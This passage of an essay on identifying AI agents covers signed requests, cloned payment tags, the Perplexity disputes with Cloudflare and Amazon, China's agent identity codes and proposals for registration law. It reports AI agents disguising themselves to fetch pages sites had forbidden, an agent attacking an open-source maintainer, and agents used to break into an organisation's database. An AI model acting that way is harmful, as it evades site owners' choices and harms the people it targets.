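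Investigators also have trouble identifying attackers by their tools. The NCSC named Artex as the framework attracting the most attention, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Recognising Artex in a server's logs therefore does little to narrow the list of suspects. Other attackers now use software custom-built for each target, analysts told Johnson, which leaves investigators no familiar program to look for. Defenders can easily detect the frameworks for now because they generate a lot of conspicuous activity, but this does not show who ordered an attack.

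Better security would have helped most of the victims more than knowing who attacked them. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software passed users' input to its database. Repairing that flaw would have stopped the attack whoever was behind it. The NCSC wrote that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. These attacks are a poor argument for making law-abiding users' agents carry identifiers, because the attackers' requests would not have included those identifiers.

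### The cloned petrol tag

A false identifier can do more harm than a missing one, because it directs suspicion at somebody else. An early example is Speedpass, an RFID tag on a keyring that let drivers pay at Exxon and Mobil petrol stations. It was more secure than an EPC tag. The pump sent the tag a random number, and the tag returned a value calculated from that number and a secret key, so a recorded response could not be reused for the next purchase.

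The weak point was the 40-bit key, which had only about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 2005 a team from Johns Hopkins University and RSA Laboratories, which included Juels, announced that it had worked out the tag's secret method of calculation and built a machine that found keys by trying them all. The researchers then made a device that the pump could not distinguish from one of their own tags, and bought petrol with it. If a criminal had copied a stranger's tag this way, the stranger would have received the bill.

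Nobody can guess agents' signing keys this way, because there are far too many possibilities, so an impostor has to steal one. AI is making theft easier too. The NCSC warned that attackers can now find in minutes "a forgotten key" that might once have gone unnoticed for years. If a deployer leaves a signing key in an old file or a public code archive, somebody else's agent may use it to assume the deployer's identity.

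A thief who has copied a signed request but not the key is easier to stop. Meunier and Major recommend that each signature include a nonce, a random value used only once. An airline can then reject the copy if it records the nonces it has seen and shares the list among all its servers, but some sites will find that too expensive.

A user is worse off when someone impersonates their agent with a stolen key than when someone merely types "traveller 4410", because a valid signature looks like proof, while a name is obviously easy to copy. The user's best evidence would be the deployer's own log, which will not contain the fraudulent booking if the thief signed it on another machine. But a deployer that failed to protect its key may be liable for the loss, and it would be supplying evidence against itself. This is a practical reason to store such logs with someone else, and for airlines to let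 customers dispute a signed booking as they can dispute a card payment.

### How common are hidden agents?

Hidden traffic is hard to measure because the counter must recognise programs that do not identify themselves. Cloudflare's best-known attempt came in August 2025, when it accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising some of its programs as an ordinary Chrome browser. Cloudflare had set up new websites with instructions for all bots to stay away, but when it asked Perplexity's search engine about them, it received details of their contents. It counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from Perplexity's declared program and 3 to 6 million from the disguised one.

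On those figures, Perplexity hid between 11% and 23% of its requests. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused it with other customers of Browserbase, a company that rents out automated browsers, and that it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase. If so, the share was about 0.2%. The test sites are good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages it had been told not to fetch, but they do not show how often, because customers of one rented browser service can look alike to the sites they visit. Signatures would have helped resolve this dispute, but only if Perplexity and Browserbase's other customers had all used them.

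### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity also makes a browser, Comet, with an optional agent that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026), Amazon objected that Perplexity did not disclose when the agent was shopping for someone, and that the agent sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers.

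In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation, as The Fashion Law explains in *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* Perplexity appealed.

The two companies disagreed about whether the assistant is comparable to a browser. Perplexity compared it to Safari filling in an address and card details at the checkout. Amazon answered that the assistant does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Perplexity also argued that Amazon wanted to stifle rivals in AI (Law360, 2026). The ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Mozilla supported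 Perplexity's appeal.

On 4 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. The anti-hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges treated the assistant as a tool. They concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges added that the ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

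Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless". On 10 September the court left the decision in place, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision does not give agents a right to hide. Rijo points out that Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The judges' reasoning may also not protect an agent that runs in a data centre, because the agent company's own machines then request the pages.

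Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, complaining among other things that it did not identify itself while browsing. An Amazon spokesperson argued that apps which buy things for customers should "operate openly" and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Amazon evidently recognised Muse without an identifier, much as researchers recognised agents by how they moved the pointer.

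Perplexity has little privacy reason to hide its agent, because the shopper was logged in and Amazon already had their name, address and payment card. Amazon lacked only the fact that an AI agent was acting for the shopper, which would have added almost nothing to what it knew about the person. On privacy grounds, then, Amazon's demand for openness is reasonable. But Amazon wanted the information in order to keep the agent out, and a company that expects a shop to turn its agent away has a commercial reason not to announce it, so agents will identify themselves reliably only where they are treated no worse for doing so.

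### What should a service do with an unsigned request?

Meunier and Major say that a website can't tell anything about a sender from a missing signature, not even whether the sender is a program or a person. But they give websites a standard way to refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signed one, and let each site decide when to use it.

Their position is almost exactly right while few agents sign, but it would become less accurate if most did. Suppose that a site receives 1,000 requests, 570 from programs and 430 from people using ordinary browsers. That is close to the web's actual mix in September 2026. Suppose also that 30 of the programs' requests are abusive, and that abusers never sign:

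| Share of honest programs' requests with a signature | Unsigned requests | Abusive share of all unsigned requests | Abusive share of unsigned requests from programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 946 | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| 95% | 487 | 6.2% | 53% |

Of all requests to the site, 3% are abusive. If honest programs sign 10% of their requests, the abusive share of unsigned requests is still only 3.2%. Even if they signed 95%, refusing every unsigned request would block about 15 innocent requests, nearly all from people, for each abusive one. A missing signature becomes informative only if the site can also tell programs from people in some other way, such as by their behaviour. The Web Bot Auth group's IETF charter excludes such techniques from its work. If abusers register new domains and sign from those, a missing signature is even less informative.

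Chan and colleagues suggested letting in agents without IDs but restricting how much they can do, because a service that cannot trace an agent afterwards has reason to limit the damage beforehand, even if it does not suspect the sender. An airline might allow every unidentified visitor 30 pages a minute. A consumer group's bot could then check 600 fares in 20 minutes without revealing who sent it, while a program testing a million stolen passwords would need 23 days. However, an attacker with 1,000 network addresses would need only 33 minutes, so the airline should also limit failed login attempts on each account.

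The limits should depend on what the agent is trying to do:

- For reading public pages, a cap on speed is enough, and it can be the same for people and programs.
- For a purchase, the shop already has a payment card and usually an account. It can ask the user to confirm an unusual order.
- For changing bank details or moving large sums, the service needs proof that the account holder agreed. Loosemore's rule of "No signature, no entry" is not enough here, because a deployer's signature does not show what the user approved.
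- For messages to strangers, the platform should cap the number that an unidentified agent can send, since the recipients never chose to deal with it.

Each of these limits works whether or not the agent identifies itself truthfully. A service that relied only on signatures would have no protection from an agent that acted through a customer's browser and sent no signature.

### Who decides which agents get in?

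Suppose a student writes an agent that compares train fares. She publishes a key on her own domain and signs every request. The train companies' websites all use the same filtering company, which keeps a list of trusted agents that doesn't include hers. She could apply, but the filtering company would then be deciding whether her agent can be used on much of the web. OpenAI and Google would not have this problem. Critics at the IETF warned of this outcome, which they described as a fast lane for well-resourced companies. The concern is stronger because the two engineers who wrote the draft work for Cloudflare, which sells filtering, and Google, which runs both a browser and agents.

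Meunier and Major have a good answer to the problem of how much money and time it takes to be recognised. They designed the protocol so that an agent and a website need no earlier relationship. The student doesn't need a registry's permission, and any website can check her signature itself with free software. Getting recognised by network address or shared secret would take her far more money or time.

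A signature lets a website recognise an agent that behaved well last week, but it gives the site no reason to admit the agent the first time. The working group chose not to standardise reputation, so the filtering companies can judge it by their own rules. Signing could even put the student at a disadvantage, because her agent might pass for an ordinary browser without a signature, while a signature from an unknown domain shows that it is a program nobody has vouched for.

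The IETF charter requires the group to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to publish advice that covers the effects on the web's openness. The group had planned to finish that advice by August 2026, before it had adopted the main draft. Two rules would answer much of the objection. Websites could treat a signed request from an unknown domain at least as well as an unsigned one, so that signing put nobody at a disadvantage. Filtering companies could publish their reasons for blocking an agent and let its developer appeal. Neither rule needs new technology, but both would limit the discretion that filtering companies sell to their customers, so the companies are unlikely to adopt them unprompted.

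## Should the law require agents to be registered?

Voluntary identifiers mostly cover agents whose operators want services to recognise them. A law could extend identification to others, but it need not go as far as a register. Governments have five main options, from weakest to strongest:

- Deployers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI.
- Deployers must also give their own name.
- Agents must carry an identifier for high-stakes actions, such as moving large sums of money.
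- Every agent must have an entry in a register.
- Every agent must have an entry in a register that also records its user's legal identity.

### Disclosing the AI and naming the deployer

The EU already requires the first of these. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. It makes exceptions where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, and for some systems that the law authorises to detect or investigate crimes. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The extension to December for systems already on the market covered only the marking of AI output.

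If the travel assistant emails a hotel owner about a step-free room, the owner should learn that an AI wrote the message. But Article 50(1) does not require the assistant to identify itself when it requests a page from an airline's website, because it is then dealing with another program.

Some US states impose narrower duties. Since 2019, California has banned people from using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Utah requires businesses to tell a customer that they are talking to an AI if the customer clearly asks.

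Even this duty can threaten anonymity, depending on how a government enforces it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to an early version of California's bill because people accused of being bots might have had to reveal who they were to prove they were human. The final law does not require such proof.

Disclosing that an agent is an AI gives a victim little to act on. Chan and colleagues note that the person may still not know which AI it is, or that attackers can manipulate it unusually easily. A hotel owner with a fraudulent booking also needs to know whom to contact.

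Naming the deployer would solve that problem for companies' agents. It would also extend an existing EU rule, which since 2000 has required businesses that offer services online to publish their name, address and email. If millions of people use the travel assistant, its deployer's name reveals almost nothing about any of them. But someone who runs their own agent is both deployer and user, so this would force them to publish their real name. A law could avoid this by covering only businesses, but it would then miss agents like the one that attacked the matplotlib maintainer.

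### China's identity codes

China has gone further towards a register. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported that three government bodies issued guidelines on agents on 8 May 2026. According to a partial translation by Sinocism, a newsletter about China, the guidelines promote a common protocol for connecting agents and support compulsory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, the media and public security.

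A national standard, GB/Z 185-2026, followed on 26 June. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reported that it aims at a single identity framework for all AI agents. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains how an agent gets its code:

1. A registration service provider verifies the agent.
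2. The provider opens an account for the agent and gives it a code that no other agent has.
3. The provider issues credentials, which the agent uses to prove that the code belongs to it.
4. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration.

The ministry's explanation does not list what the code contains. A closely related design probably gives a good idea. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents*, proposed it to the IETF, and it divides the system into nearly the same five parts as the Chinese standard. Its "Agent Identity Code" may contain the following:

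| Part of the code | What it identifies | Closest part of an EPC |
|---|---|---|
| Registration centre | The body that registered the agent | None |
| Agent provider | The company that supplies the agent | Company number |
| Serial number of the agent | The registered agent | Product number |
| Serial number of the instance | One running copy | Serial number of the item |
| Check code | Nothing; such codes usually catch copying errors | None |

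None of these parts names the user, but someone could still use an instance number to track a user. The ministry says that each code belongs to "one single agent" but doesn't explain whether two users' copies of the travel assistant would count as one agent or two. All the assistant's users would share a code if their copies count as one agent, but each copy would have its own serial number if they count as separate agents.

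The difference matters because the standard requires two agents to verify each other's identity before any interaction. The travel assistant would have to identify itself to an airline's agent just to ask about a fare. A code that identified only the product would reveal little about the user, but an instance code would let airlines and hotels match their records.

*Issuing ID Cards to “AI”!* (Lu, 2026) reports that the organisers of a ceremony in Beijing in July issued just over 2,000 codes to agents in important industries. Because there are so few codes, they probably identify products or companies' own systems, not every user's copy.

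The standard is not compulsory yet. The letters GB/Z mark it as guidance. Zhu Meina, an official at the market regulator, said this would leave room for trial and error. But Zhu said the regulator would make the identity-code standards mandatory "in due course", according to Securities Times' *“National Standard” for Agent Interconnection Released*. More than 50 companies were already testing the standards. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from a European standards office in China, reports that the regulator wants results from pilot organisations first. It warns European companies that every agent operating in China may soon need a code.

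Other parts of a national system are also appearing. In October the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, opened a trial network that registers agents, checks their identities and lets other agents look them up, according to Securities Times' *CAICT's Agent Identifier and Identity Network Opens to the Public*.

### Can a Chinese agent code lead to its user?

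In November 2026, 11 Chinese government bodies issued rules that offer a way to connect an agent to a verified person. The rules, set out in the Beijing internet regulator's *Notice on Issuing the Provisions on Distributed Digital Identity* (2026), create a voluntary digital identity made up of an identifier, secret keys and signed statements about the holder. For individuals, the police ministry checks who the applicant is. Article 34 encourages using these identities to identify agents.

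Article 12 lets holders issue their own credentials, for example to authorise someone to handle business for them. If the travel assistant could hold such a credential, an airline could check that a real customer had authorised it. The user might not have to give the airline a name, but the police ministry would have verified the user's identity.

Article 38 limits commercial tracking. Companies that provide services based on these identities may link an identifier to a customer's other account data only if they need to, have the customer's consent and explain the purpose. They may not use records of identity checks for profiling or targeted advertising.

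China's limits on what companies may do with the identifier matter because the rules define it as unique and permanent. Article 37 also requires the bodies that verify applicants to archive complete records of the process for supervision and auditing, and it gives no date for deleting them.

China's agent standard and digital identity rules do not yet create a compulsory register of agents' users, because the standard is guidance and the digital identity is voluntary. But a future rule could require people to register an agent with a verified identity, and most of the necessary systems would already exist.

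A register can also be public without naming any person. Beijing's Economic-Technological Development Area has introduced 29-digit codes for humanoid robots. Anyone can scan a robot's code with a phone to see its manufacturer, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026). Someone hurt by a robot can then find out which company to complain to. But if a robot always accompanied the same person, others could track that person by the robot's code.

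### The United States and Singapore

American agencies have focused on agents inside organisations. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on how organisations could use existing login and authorisation standards for their agents. NIST's guidance does not bind private companies.

In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system for people, devices and agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) described the idea as a digital "birth certificate". Cossa was concerned that an agent may receive everything it needs to work independently, whereas security systems normally give each user as little access as possible. He said the government had no identity system shared by all its agencies, and he planned to test tools for one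 that autumn.

Cossa was talking about the government's own systems, so his remarks don't support registering the public's agents. An intelligence agency has to know which programs can read its files, and its staff already expect it to record what they do at work. Someone using an agent at home to compare flights has no such relationship with the websites it visits.

Singapore's framework for agents, published in January 2026, is voluntary and creates no register. HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts the framework's bottom-up approach with China's top-down guidelines, which give priority to 19 areas of use.

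A government does not have to run the register itself. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a federated register, which several organisations would run together. The proposal is one engineer's draft, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Sharing the work could prevent one body from controlling every entry, but the "durable identity" Drake aims for could make long-term tracking easier whoever runs the register.

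### Would compulsion reach the right agents?

The main argument for mandatory registration is that voluntary schemes miss the people who cause the most harm. Opponents can reply that those people won't obey a law either, especially if they run a downloaded model on their own computer.

Supporters of registration can answer that regulators don't have to find every agent. The law could require banks to refuse payments from unregistered agents, wherever the models run. The same approach works for cars, because police can stop a car without a number plate even if they know nothing about its owner.

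Police can see that a car has no plate, but an agent working through a customer's browser may look like the customer. To keep out unregistered agents, a website would have to make its human visitors prove that they are human. Banks already identify their customers and can ask them to confirm a payment. If news sites and discussion forums also had to identify their visitors, people could no longer read or post there anonymously.

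A legal requirement may also be unnecessary if large companies can persuade others to adopt a scheme. Chan and colleagues point to HTTPS, which encrypts web connections and checks a site's domain. No central authority enforced its use, but it became normal because browser makers, search engines and other organisations promoted it.

HTTPS is an encouraging precedent for signed requests, but a poor one for identifying users. A shop that uses HTTPS benefits directly when customers trust its website, while identifying an agent's user mainly benefits other people. Market pressure may therefore be enough to spread signatures where signing requests brings better service, but it is unlikely to produce identifiers that help victims.

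### Do victims need a name?

A victim usually has to identify someone before going to court. If the law had required the matplotlib agent's operator to register, and the operator had complied, the maintainer could have found them within minutes.

But an operator who took care to keep any one company from seeing all of the agent's work might well have ignored a registration requirement. A law could punish failure to register, which would be easier to prove than who had ordered the post, but someone would still have had to find the operator first.

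Some victims need compensation more than they need to know who harmed them. Drivers must have insurance, and European countries also have funds that pay people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A legislature could similarly make deployers pay for certain losses when they can't identify the customer whose agent caused them. Deployers would then have a reason to verify the identity of customers who want to move large sums, but could let people who only compare fares remain anonymous. This rule would not help the victims of an operator who runs an agent without a deployer, although a compensation fund could.

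### Cost, exclusion and anonymous speech

The burden of registration depends on what counts as an agent. If the travel assistant is one agent, its deployer registers it once. If each instance counts, and 10 million users each start five a day, the register has to accept 50 million entries a day, or about 580 a second. Most of these entries would describe programs that ran for a few minutes and harmed nobody. A law that requires "every agent" to register must define an agent as either a product or a running copy.

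Even a register of products could exclude small developers. A €100 fee would not deter OpenAI, but it might stop a student from publishing an agent that compares train fares. If registration were free, developers would still face paperwork and the risk of rejection. If agents had to prove their registration before every interaction, anyone who could suspend an entry could also shut that agent out of the whole network. That power is useful against an agent that is sending spam, but a government could use it against a company it disliked, so the law would need to give owners a quick way to appeal.

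A register that includes users' names also threatens anonymous speech. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that banned anonymous campaign leaflets. A US law requiring people to register their names before using agents to publish political messages would face a similar objection. Supporters could reply that the register would be closed to the public, as records of car owners are. That would protect speakers from angry strangers, but officials with access and anyone who stole the data could still identify them.

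If a central register held 10 million users' names and there were a 1% chance each year that somebody stole it, theft would expose an average of 100,000 people a year.

Deployers already hold many of these names, so abolishing the register would not remove the danger. If 100 deployers each hold 100,000 names and each has the same 1% annual risk of theft, the average number exposed is still 100,000 a year. The chance of at least one theft rises to about 63%, but each theft exposes 100,000 people instead of 10 million. A central register is worse if deployers also keep their copies of the names, because a thief can then steal them from either place.

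### Four questions for any law

RFID tags, printers' dots, number plates and South Korea's real-name rule suggest four questions about any identifier. They concern who can read it, how long the records last, who can find out the name behind it, and what happens if the authorities want to use it for something else. The answers for agents depend on the details of each law, but the likely ones are:

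| What the law requires | Who can read the identifier | How long records last | Who can reach the user's name | If the purpose changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing the AI | Nobody, since there is no identifier | No new records | Nobody, through the disclosure | Little to reuse |
| Naming the deployer | Anyone who deals with the agent | As long as the deployer keeps its logs | The deployer, and authorities that can demand its logs | Authorities can demand logs for new reasons |
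| Identifiers for high-stakes actions | The bank or platform involved | A fixed period, if the law sets one | The deployer or bank, and a court | The list of actions can grow |
| Registering every agent | Services and other agents, perhaps everyone | Possibly forever | The deployer, or anyone if an individual registers under their own name | Officials can exclude agents for new reasons |
| Registering users' legal identities | Depends on whether the law seals the entries | As long as the register exists | The register's operator, whoever can give it orders, and thieves | Old records can identify people for new reasons |

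Rules requiring disclosure and the naming of business deployers easily pass these tests. Requiring identifiers for high-stakes actions is also defensible, because the services that handle such actions often know the customer already. The law itself should list these actions, so that a regulator can't extend the list without a legislative vote. It should also set a date for deleting the records. Chan and colleagues suggest that the retention period could depend on the use, much as financial institutions must keep records for set periods.

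A general register of products is harder to justify. It would reveal little about users, but victims would often learn no more from it than the deployer's name. A product register makes the most sense in fields such as healthcare, where a regulator may need to find and suspend every copy of a faulty product.

A register of users' legal identities does worst on all four questions unless the law requires sealed entries, split control and timely deletion. Even then, it would include every user whose agent had done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that whoever receives a user's identity can pass it on, intentionally or not. A court order controls the first disclosure much better than what recipients do afterwards.

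A scheme's purpose can also change before its trials have finished. China's programme for registering agents is voluntary today, but the regulator has already said that it intends to make the codes compulsory. A legislature that wants people to trust a voluntary scheme can promise that any later duty will apply only to records made after the change. Not collecting names is a stronger safeguard, because a later legislature could break the promise but could not recover names that the register never held.
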